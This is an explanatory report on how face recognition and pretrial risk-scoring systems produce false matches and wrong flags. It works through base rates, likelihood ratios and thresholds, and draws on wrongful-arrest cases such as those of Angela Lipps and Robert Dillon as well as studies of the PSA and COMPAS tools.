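# Wrongful detention and failure to decide in automated systems that act on predictions about people

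## What these systems predict, and the ways they can fail

Police forces, courts, immigration agencies, schools and AI companies use software that predicts who a person is, what they are doing or what they will do next. Officials then stop, search, detain or report people partly because of the prediction. Some of this software uses recent machine learning, such as the neural networks behind most modern face recognition. Some is little more than a formula that turns a defendant's age and criminal record into a score. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a survey from the American research organisation RAND, treats both as AI and counts risk scoring among the most mature and widely deployed tools in criminal justice.

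These systems can miss a real threat or report one that isn't there. According to Warren and colleagues, Omnilert's software, which scans camera footage for guns, failed to detect a handgun during a school shooting in Nashville and mistook a student's bag of crisps for a weapon in Baltimore County, Maryland. A system can also fail without giving a wrong answer, when nobody reaches a decision while a person waits in a cell.

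### Identity, present conduct and future conduct

A prediction about identity concerns whether someone is the person the police want. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a trial, run from June to October 2026, in which cameras turned each passing face into a numerical template and software compared it with the templates of people on a police list. A prediction about present conduct concerns what someone is doing or carrying now, as when the Baltimore County software flagged the crisps. A prediction about future conduct concerns what someone will do later. For example, courts use pretrial risk tools to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or endanger the public if released.

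These predictions differ in when they can be checked. Fingerprints can establish someone's identity within hours, and a search shows whether a person has a gun in their pocket. Nothing available on the day of the decision can show what a defendant would do next month, and if the judge orders detention, nobody will ever learn what the defendant would have done if released.

### Who acts on the prediction

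Several people, or none, may be involved between a prediction and a person's detention. Some systems act by themselves, as when an iris scanner keeps a prison door shut. Others produce a flag, which is an output that a person is a match, a threat or high risk, and people act on it. British Transport Police began a six-month trial of one such system, live face recognition, at London stations in February 2026. When the software raises an alert on a possible match, an officer compares the camera image with the person and decides whether to speak to them. In courts, the machine usually advises a judge, who sees a risk score and then orders detention or release. The judge may also ignore the score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, treats a tool's accuracy and its effect on decisions as separate questions, because a highly accurate recommendation may have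 little practical effect if judges routinely ignore it.

Flags and advice are by far the most common arrangements in detention. Comprehensive data on adoption are scarce, but the RAND taxonomy is consistent with this. Warren and colleagues mark all five of their categories of individual risk assessment as requiring human review before anyone acts. They mark face recognition as either fully automated or subject to review, but only the matching can be fully automated, since a police officer still makes the arrest. American law also pushes toward human review. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky wrote that constitutional protections forbid arrests based solely on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

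When people act on a system's alerts, the system's error and a person's detention are separate events, and either can happen without the other. In Baltimore County in October 2025, software flagged a student's Doritos bag as a gun. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that school safety officials quickly established that there was no weapon, but armed police still came and handcuffed the student. Spokespersons for Omnilert and the school district told The Baltimore Banner that the technology was working as intended. That description is defensible because the software's job is to prompt a human check, so the handcuffing has to be explained by what people did after the alert. In London, by contrast, the main police force's figures in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* show ten false alerts among more than three million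 faces, and no arrests from those alerts.

### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Suppose 1,000 travellers pass a checkpoint, 50 of them are wanted by the police, and officers hold everyone the software flags and nobody else. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and real crowds contain far fewer wanted people.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40 (correct action) | 95 (false alarm) | 135 |
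| No flag | 10 (miss) | 855 (correct inaction) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag on a person who is not the one sought, poses no threat or would not have offended. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to flag or act on a person who is the one sought or who goes on to do harm.

"Correct" in the table means only that the prediction was true. Wrongful detention means holding a person who should not be held, either because of a factual error or because the grounds do not justify it. The 95 travellers in the false-alarm cell are wrongfully detained because of a factual error. Some of the 40 wanted travellers might also be wrongfully detained despite a correct prediction, for example if the police want them only as witnesses and have no power to hold them.

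The base rate is the share of people assessed for whom the predicted thing is true, which in the table is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of those 50 people whom the system flags, here 40, or 80%. The remaining 20% are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of the other 950 people whom the system flags, here 95, or 10%.

An officer at the checkpoint cannot use any of these figures directly, because the officer knows only that the software has flagged someone, not whether that person is wanted. The officer needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are actually wanted, which is 40 of 135, or about 30%. Although the software catches most wanted travellers and clears nine in ten of the others, about seven in ten of the people in the holding room are there by mistake.

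The likelihood ratio connects these figures. It is the number of times more often the system flags people for whom the prediction is true than people for whom it is false, so it equals sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate: 80% over 10%, or 8. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

Before any flag, the odds that a traveller is wanted are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 8, making them 8 to 19. That is a probability of 8 in 27, or about 30%, as before.

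The formula shows that the share of correct flags depends heavily on how many of the people scanned are wanted. If half of them are wanted, the same software, with the same likelihood ratio of 8, gives odds of 8 to 1 after a flag, so 89% of flags are correct. If one in 1,000 is wanted, the odds are 8 to 999 and fewer than 1% of flags are correct. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American scientific review of the lie detector, applies this arithmetic to a test that catches half of all liars. Among criminal suspects who already have an even chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying. Among employees of whom one in 1,000 is a serious security risk, the figure is 0.4%. Tools that predict future conduct have the same difficulty when the violence they predict is rare.

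Police statistics on face recognition are easy to misread for this reason. In Western Australia, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, 9 of them incorrect. The Western Australia Police Force reports the error as 0.00065%, which is 9 divided by all the faces scanned and so approximately the false alarm rate. But about 3% of the alerts were wrong. That is still a good result, but it is the figure that matters to someone an officer has just approached.

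Two London trials of live facial recognition had similar false alarm rates but differed in the share of alerts that were correct. In Croydon, cameras scanned over 470,000 faces with one false alert, and police made more than 170 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. At railway stations, the transport police scanned over half a million faces and got one alert, which was a misidentification, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against the technology. A force could quote a false alarm rate of roughly one in half a million for either trial, even though nearly every alert in Croydon seems to have been right and the only one at the stations was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate anything from, however, and the group's description of a "100% fail rate" makes too much of it.

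None of these figures includes misses. In Western Australia, the system deleted the data immediately when it found no match, so it kept no record of wanted people it failed to recognise.

### Moving the threshold

Most of this software produces a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system flags or acts. In face recognition, the score measures how similar two faces are. The table below shows what the same software might do at the invented checkpoint with three different thresholds.

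| Threshold | Wanted people flagged | Misses | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 2 | 285 | 14% | 3.2 |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% | 8 |
| High | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% | 25 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high flags 76 fewer innocent travellers but misses 15 more wanted people. Lowering it catches 8 more wanted people but causes 190 more false alarms. This trade-off is unavoidable because the scores of innocent and wanted people overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some of them. An innocent man who closely resembles a fugitive may score higher than a real fugitive whose police photograph is ten years old.

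Better information changes the scores themselves. Suppose the police replace the old photographs with recent ones, and the software now flags 45 of the 50 wanted travellers and only 38 of the other 950. Compared with the middle setting, misses fall from 10 to 5 and false alarms from 95 to 38. According to the National Research Council, greater accuracy reduces both errors, while at any given level of accuracy, changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. An officer can also add information by taking a fingerprint and waiting for the result.

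When the base rate is low, catching most of the true cases can mean wrongly flagging far more people. In one of the Council's examples, 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and the agency sets its lie-detector test to catch 16 of them. The test would also flag about 1,600 of the 9,980 others, even if it were more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be. An agency can avoid these false alarms by using what the Council calls a "friendly" threshold, which hardly anyone fails, but then most spies pass too. Several federal agencies appeared to have done this, though the Council's evidence was anecdotal.

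A target for the false alert rate can look stricter than it is. In November 2025, the British Home Office tried live face recognition on arrivals at the Welsh port of Holyhead, with a match threshold of 0.64 and a target false alert rate of 0.1%. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the cameras saw about 7,500 faces, and that the trial led to two interventions, one arrest or other disposal, and no incorrect alerts. At the target rate, the system would have produced seven or eight false alerts, several times the number of people it led officers to stop.

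### When no decision comes in time

In the four outcomes, somebody acts or decides not to. A fifth outcome, failure to decide, occurs when no decision has been made by the time one is needed. This can happen because the software gave no usable answer, an official never opened the file or a hearing came too late.

If nobody decides what to do with a person, the default determines what happens to them. Their file can stay open indefinitely, but in the meantime they are either in custody or free. Someone already in a cell often stays there by default, while someone the police have not yet stopped stays free.

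Face recognition software used by investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, mistakenly rated Jalil Richardson an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car. Police arrested him in North Carolina, where he lived, and he spent 86 days in jail, 33 there and 53 in Jacksonville, before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The sheriff's office disputes that the match was the deciding factor in his arrest. Whatever part the match played, the length of his detention also depended on how long it took for someone to decide to free him.

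In the checkpoint example, the default determines which harm occurs. Suppose that officers hold all 135 flagged travellers until a fingerprint office can confirm who they are, and that the office checks 100 of them, in no particular order, before a legal deadline. Of the remaining 35, about 25 will be innocent and about 10 will be wanted. If the default is custody, all 35 stay in the cells, including the innocent travellers, whereas if it is release, all 35 leave, including the wanted people whom the software had correctly flagged.

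## Detaining the wrong person: identity matches treated as proof

American police have arrested people for crimes committed hundreds of miles from their homes because face recognition software picked their photographs out of a large collection. In several of these cases, bank statements or other records later showed that the person was somewhere else when the crime happened. Anyone who searches for one face among millions should expect some wrong matches. These matches lead to wrongful arrests when officers treat them as proof of identity without checking them.

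### How a face search works

Face recognition software converts an image of a face into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as the face's template. Developers train the software so that photographs of the same person produce more similar vectors than photographs of different people do. To search for an unknown person, the software compares the new image's vector with that of every image in a gallery, such as a police collection of mugshots. It gives each pair a similarity score and ranks the gallery images from most to least similar.

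Some systems can return "no match". The British Home Office authorised one in autumn 2026 to find people with outstanding deportation orders or court warrants. According to Arthur's *UK Authorises Live Facial Recognition to Track Immigration Offenders* (2026), the software alerts an operator only when a passer-by may match someone on a watchlist. "No match" is the correct result for nearly everyone who walks past such a camera.

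Detectives who search for a face from crime footage often use a different design. Because they want suggestions, the software returns the closest candidates in its gallery, however weak the match. If the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, every candidate is the wrong person. No improvement in the software can change that, because it has no way to report that there is no match. Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's, makes this point in a lawsuit described in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

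A detective cannot tell from the similarity score whether this has happened. The score measures how alike two images are, and a stranger's photograph can score very high. The police report on Dillon gave the match as 93%, which a reader could easily mistake for a 93% chance that he was the man in the picture. In a lawsuit over an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, a former security guard swore that the casino's system produced up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing alike. The guard put the share of false alerts near 50%, while the casino's security director testified that it was about 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

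### Why large galleries produce false matches

A system that can answer "no match" will still match some strangers. Let *f* be the false match rate, the probability that images of two different people score above the threshold. Searching a gallery of *N* strangers takes *N* comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is *fN*. Each comparison has a probability of 1 − *f* of not producing a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that none of them produces one is (1 − *f*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one false match is

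1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The table below uses an illustrative value of one in a million for *f*, not the measured rate of any product. The last column assumes that the culprit is in the gallery and that the software is certain to match them.

| Images in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Chance that a given match is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | about 50% |
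| 200 million | 200 | almost 100% | about 0.5% |

The likelihood ratio here is 100% divided by one in a million, which is one million. That is very strong evidence by most standards. But before the search, the odds that a particular person in the larger gallery is the culprit are only 1 to 200 million. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 1 to 200.

Police search galleries of this size. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) describes a Homeland Security database of 250 million images. The Florida system that picked out Dillon gave police access to tens of millions of mugshots and driving licence photographs at its peak in 2021, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. For a search of 200 million images to have a 1% chance of a false match, *f* would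 have to be about one in 20 billion.

Gallery size also helps explain how live cameras can have good results when face recognition has led to these arrests. If the watchlist in the Western Australian trial had held 1,000 people (an assumed number), the trial's 9 wrong alerts would mean a false match rate of about 6.5 in a billion per comparison, about 150 times lower than the rate in the table. At that rate, a search of 200 million images would still produce 1.3 false matches on average.

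The formula simplifies real searches. Comparisons are not fully independent, because a gallery may hold brothers, or five photographs of the same man. The false match rate also varies with the quality of the image and the people compared. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a defence lawyers' association argue that the software is less accurate for people of colour, in a brief reported in Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. A model police policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet addresses this by requiring a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, and leaves each force to fill in the percentage. That is sensible, but an officer also needs to know the size of the gallery to judge how far to trust a match.

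### Leads and corroboration

Face search can still help a detective who has a picture of a thief but no name. Even a list of ten people, nine of them innocent, is a place to start. In Cleveland, police investigating a killing in February 2024 had footage from a nearby shop. A search with software from the company Clearview AI returned several candidates, and when police searched the home of one of them, Qeyeon Tolbert, they found a gun that they say was the murder weapon. Clearview tells its users to treat results only as leads. Jay Greenwood, a defence lawyer whose client spent months in jail after a false match, agrees that face search "should be one of the tools that law enforcement can use", as long as officers verify the result with other tools.

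Using matches as leads is therefore reasonable as long as police rule out the wrong candidates before they arrest anyone. To do that, they need corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the match that they would be likely to find if the candidate committed the crime and unlikely to find if the candidate only looks like the person who did.

Suppose that, in the search of 200 million images, a detective checks whether a matched person's phone was near the crime, and that this is true of the culprit but of only one in 10,000 other people. A positive result multiplies the 1-to-200 odds that the person is the culprit by 10,000, making them 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Comparing the faces again provides much weaker evidence, because the software matched the 200 strangers for their resemblance to the picture.

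An eyewitness who confirms a software match may add less evidence than a jury would think. Police obtained the warrant for Dillon using the match and a statement from a restaurant employee who had picked his photograph from a line-up. But if the software chose Dillon because he resembled the man on camera, a witness who remembers that man may well choose Dillon too, whether or not he is guilty.

Dillon's suit claims that better evidence was available. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the man at the McDonald's was collecting food ordered in advance, so the restaurant probably had his payment details, and that the manager knew him as a regular customer. Dillon lived about 300 miles away. A search of licence plate reader records found none of his vehicles near the town around the time of the crime. Dillon alleges that investigators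 never asked the restaurant for its ordering records, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that officers built a case to confirm the match instead of testing it. Deputies arrested him in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the crime. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search, declined to comment on the suit.

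Officers who already trust an identity match may use it to discount an alibi, even though the alibi ought to make them doubt the match. Police did this with Dillon, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Jason Killinger, the man arrested at the casino in Reno, had an official driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that he might have had an accomplice inside the state's motor vehicle department. A detective who later investigated found no evidence of this and concluded from video that Killinger and the man the casino had banned were different people.

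### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman using stolen identities withdrew money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card used in one of the frauds through Clearview's facial recognition software. They took Angela Lipps, a grandmother living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee, as the closest candidate.

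West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo. They brought no charges themselves because they lacked the evidence to charge anyone, according to Sottile in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports Lipps's allegation that a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect based on the same lead and decided not to seek a warrant.

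The main problem with this lead was that the photograph on a fake card does not have to show the person using it, as Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later explained. Even a perfect match would have established only whose picture was on the card. Security cameras had filmed the woman at the bank, but Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that someone had run a face search on those images too. Nobody had sent the images to the state intelligence centre that normally runs these searches for Fargo, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).

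A Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, sought a warrant, and a judge signed it on 1 July 2025. Officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She stayed in jail in Tennessee until late October, when officers flew her to North Dakota. Greenwood, her court-appointed lawyer, obtained bank records from her family. They showed her depositing benefit cheques and buying cigarettes and petrol near her home when she was supposedly in Fargo. On 23 December, the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and the jail released her the next day, 163 days after her arrest.

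The false match may not explain all of those days. Gulf News reports that, according to court records, part of her custody in Tennessee was for probation violations connected with earlier, unrelated conduct. Fargo's current police chief, Travis Stefonowicz, said in Fox News' *Facial recognition error wrongfully imprisons grandmother* that his department could not tell whether she was held there so long because of the violation or because she fought extradition. Greenwood says she did fight it. The fraud charges more clearly explain her later detention in North Dakota, where she was in jail for at least 54 days, part of which passed before the detective knew she was there.

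In September 2026, Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million. She alleges that Heck sought the warrant without corroborating the match, that no witness from the banks had identified her, and that she did not look like the woman in the footage, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The city and Heck deny that he presented Lipps as positively identified or relied on the match alone. They say investigators also used other methods, and they claim immunity and good faith, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. They acknowledge that Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and gave officers no in-house training in it. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026)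 reported on 2 December that the city wants the judge to dismiss the case permanently.

The defendants' one good argument is that a prosecutor and a judge both found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Its strength depends on what Heck told the prosecutor and the judge, which the two sides dispute, and on what the other investigative methods were. Greenwood says that detectives did nothing more than look at Lipps's social media pages. If he is right, they had seen more pictures of a woman who resembled the photograph on the card, but had no independent evidence that she had ever been in North Dakota.

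Zibolski admitted in March 2026 that his department had overlooked steps in the investigation. He banned detectives from using West Fargo's system, and the department adopted a formal policy on face recognition. But it has not declared Lipps innocent. The court dismissed the charges, but prosecutors can refile them, and Fargo police say the investigation is still open.

### The Osorio ruling

A warrant application gives a judge the chance to stop a bad arrest, but only if the police disclose how they identified the suspect. That disclosure is the central issue in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit in Kentucky. In August 2024, a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in the city of Florence and left when the cashier doubted his driving licence. According to Osorio, Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's cameras through facial recognition software, which linked it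 to a mugshot of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile under a different name. Kilmer told the court only that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools and that it matched the video.

Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he stayed in custody until he got bail on 24 January, according to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he proved that he had been working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Kilmer's own department had a policy that a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

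On 6 November 2026, in the Kentucky ruling against arrests based solely on AI, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's suit against Kilmer to continue. He found "good reason" to think the court would have refused the warrant had Kilmer fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer objected that Osorio could cite no earlier case forbidding an arrest based only on face recognition. Meredith answered that no earlier case was needed because the violation was obvious. He imagined a detective who consults a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each person he passes on a street and then tells a court that he used investigative tools.

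The comparison understates the software's reliability, as Meredith partly conceded when he wrote that it was probably more reliable than the toy. The toy's answers carry no information, whereas a face match can greatly raise the odds of guilt. But his conclusion holds even for good software, because in a gallery of 200 million, a match that raises the odds a millionfold is still probably wrong without corroborating evidence.

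At this stage of the case, the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still win immunity if the evidence supports a different account. The ruling came from a single trial court, so it does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

In June 2026, Common Dreams reported that police in the United States had wrongfully arrested at least 15 people because of incorrect face recognition results. CBS News put the number at "over a dozen" in the same month.

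These figures are a minimum. A case becomes known only if someone discovers that police used face recognition, establishes that the match was wrong and makes it public. Police can prevent the discovery by describing the search vaguely, as Osorio says Kilmer did, or by not mentioning it. In the Cleveland case, police did not mention the search when they applied for a warrant, so a trial judge excluded the alleged murder weapon from evidence. Prosecutors appealed. An innocent person who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never learn that police used face recognition to identify them.

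In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state must tell criminal defendants about any use of face recognition in the investigation, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that filed a brief in the case. More disclosure would probably raise the count of known wrongful arrests even if the true number stayed the same. The count also can't be used to calculate how often searches go wrong, because nobody knows how many searches led to arrests.

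### Mobile Fortify

The detectives in these cases had weeks or months to check a match, but immigration agents use face search on people standing in front of them. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, became publicly known in June 2025. An agent photographs a person, and the app sends the image to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a government database for them. The person has no opportunity to refuse, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nobody, according to an official document summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

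Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has told lawmakers that its facial recognition app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. But during a raid in Oregon, the app returned two different names, both wrong, for a woman agents had detained, according to a border official's testimony obtained by 404 Media (*ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*).

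Agents had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, so one woman's case cannot show how often it is wrong. But the case refutes the claim that a result is definitive, because the app gave her two different names and at most one can be right. An agent who had scanned her only once would have seen a wrong name with nothing to contradict it. ICE's preference for the app over a birth certificate makes such errors harder to correct. Agents have reason to question a birth certificate, since people can forge or borrow documents, but it is evidence independent of the face match. An agent who always believes the app will disregard that evidence whenever the two conflict.

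ICE has since moved to extend the technology to local police. Documents published in June 2026 describe a version called the ICE Task Force Module, which is probably the same app under another name. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies could receive it, and Raw Story gave the figure as over 1,200 police departments in 32 states. When the plan came out, it was unclear how ICE would train local officers or whether a person could challenge a wrong match. ICE was still expanding its use of biometric identification in the field in autumn 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*.

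## Predicting what a person will do: why most high-risk flags for rare violence are wrong

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial cannot check a risk score the way a detective can check a doubtful face match against bank records or phone data, because the predicted conduct has not happened yet. Pretrial risk tools predict better than chance, but violence by people awaiting trial is rare enough that most of those flagged for it would not be arrested for it if released.

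### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring formula developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Dozens of American jurisdictions give its results to judges (Imai, Shin and colleagues 2026, *Triage Score*). Court staff apply it to official records before the defendant's first hearing, without an interview.

The formula has nine inputs: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours (lesser offences), for felonies and for violence, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. Different combinations produce three results, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that maintains the tool. Two are scores from 1 to 6, one estimating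 the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing and the other the risk of any new arrest. The third is a "violence flag", which is either present or absent.

*The Public Safety Assessment*, a Kentucky study by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, lists the points that lead to a violence flag. A current violent charge adds two points, plus one more if the defendant is 20 or younger. A pending charge adds one, any earlier conviction adds one, and earlier violent convictions add one or two. Four points are enough for a flag. A 19-year-old arrested for assault while another charge is pending therefore gets the flag even with no prior convictions.

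APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand or combine them into one. Local officials write a table that turns the scores into a recommendation. APPR says the tool itself doesn't recommend release or detention. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the two six-point scores together give a risk level from 1 to 5, and a violence flag raises that level by one.

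In the county that includes Albuquerque, New Mexico, the top category means the judge should hold a hearing on whether the legal conditions for detention are met, and otherwise release the defendant under the strictest conditions. Many other jurisdictions treat the highest scores as a recommendation to detain, according to *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?* (Moore, Ferguson and Guerin, 2023).

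### How informative a flag would have to be

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, asks how strongly a flag must separate violent from non-violent defendants before it is right more often than wrong. The answer follows from Bayes' theorem, by which a flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. With a base rate of *b*, the odds before a flag are *b*/(1 − *b*). For a positive predictive value of at least *a*, the odds after it must be at least *a*/(1 − *a*). Dividing the required odds by the starting odds gives

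likelihood ratio ≥ [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *b*)/*b*].

The likelihood ratio a flag needs grows with the certainty a court wants and with the rarity of the violence. Pollanen puts the share of released defendants whom police arrest for a violent felony before trial at 2% to 5% in most jurisdictions. At 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 0.97/0.03, or about 32, to be right half the time. He estimates that current tools achieve between 2 and 6.

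| Base rate | Ratio needed to be right 25% of the time | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent felony if released, and that a tool flags 40% of them and 10% of everyone else (a likelihood ratio of 4). It flags 12 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so 11% of its flags are right. For half of its flags to be right while it still identifies those 12, it could wrongly flag only 12 of the other 970 defendants.

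A probability of one half is only a convenient benchmark, and it doesn't settle what probability would justify detention. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* cites Szmukler's earlier use of the same arithmetic for violence among psychiatric patients. Pollanen's contribution is to show how far pretrial tools are from the ratio they would need.

### What existing tools achieve

Courts' own records offer a check on his estimate of 2 to 6, which rests on one public dataset and on inferences from other published statistics. DeMichele and colleagues examined 164,597 Kentucky cases in which the defendant was released. Police made a new violent arrest in 1.1% of all these cases, in 3.0% of those with a violence flag and in 1.0% of those without one. Flagged cases were therefore about three times as likely as the others to end in a violent arrest, but 97% of the flags were still wrong.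 These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. At a base rate of 1.1%, a flag would need a ratio of about 90 to be right half the time. The flag also missed 1,501 of the 1,826 cases that ended in a violent arrest.

In New Mexico, Moore and colleagues followed 15,134 felony defendants after release. Of the 453 who had both the highest new-arrest score and a violence flag, prosecutors charged 30, or about 7%, with a new violent felony, compared with 3% of the whole group, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Prosecutors filed no new charges of any kind against 71% of the 453.

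Results elsewhere vary with the local base rate and with what counts as violence. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, reports in *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments* that 8.6% to 11% of people with the flag were re-arrested within six months. In Cook County, Illinois, the figure was below 1%, according to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*.

Pollanen converts these percentages into a "number needed to detain", the number of flagged people a court would have to hold to prevent one offence. It equals 1 divided by the positive predictive value. The number is 33 for the Kentucky flag. For the New Mexico group, it is 14 or 15 for a violent felony but about 9 if violent misdemeanours count too, so it means little unless the offence is specified. The calculation also assumes that detention prevents the offence and causes no others. Studies that DeMichele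 and colleagues cite have conflicting results on whether time in jail makes people more likely to offend afterwards. If it does, preventing one offence overall would require detaining more people than these figures suggest.

Pollanen's estimate uses a public dataset on COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. In Pollanen's analysis, 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for violence had received a high violence score, compared with 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. About 47% of the flags were correct. That looks much better than the PSA's record, but the base rate in this dataset was 17.3%, because the dataset covers a broader outcome than violent felonies before trial. At a base rate of 3%, the same likelihood ratio would make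 12% of flags correct, and between eight and nine people would be detained for each offence prevented.

Even the 47% is probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year files include people scored too recently for two years of follow-up, but only if they reoffended. In the file on reoffending of all kinds, this raised the base rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and the share of flags that were correct (the positive predictive value) from 52% to 61%. It hardly changed the false alarm rate, which is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, or the miss rate, which is calculated only among people who did. The violence file has the same fault, so its likelihood ratio, which depends only on those two rates, is more trustworthy than its positive predictive value.

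A flag is weaker evidence when the threshold is lower. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted both medium and high violence scores as flags, in a larger dataset with a base rate of about 11%. The likelihood ratio was 1.89, and 20% of flags were correct.

### Recalibration and ranking scores

A developer who learns that most flags are wrong might recalibrate the tool by adjusting its scores to match observed frequencies. If a tool gives a group of defendants a 40% risk and police later arrest 11% of them, the developer can relabel the group as 11%. A judge learns more from "11%" than from "high risk", and Pollanen wants risk reports to include how often a flag is correct.

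But recalibration cannot make more of the flags correct. It changes defendants' scores but keeps them in the same order, so for every old threshold there is a new one that flags the same people. Sensitivity, the false alarm rate and the ratio between them therefore stay the same. Pollanen proves this for any adjustment that always gives a higher new score to a higher old one. Some methods also give neighbouring scores the same new value, which only removes distinctions between people.

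Raising the threshold can increase the likelihood ratio, since the highest scorers are usually the riskiest. Pollanen accepts that an extreme threshold might make more than half of a tool's flags correct, but it would flag very few people and miss most of the violence. The PSA seems unable to pass 50% even at its highest threshold. In Kentucky, the violence points also form a six-point scale, and among defendants at the top of that scale, police made an arrest for a violent offense in only 3.5% of cases with white defendants and 4.7% of cases with Black defendants.

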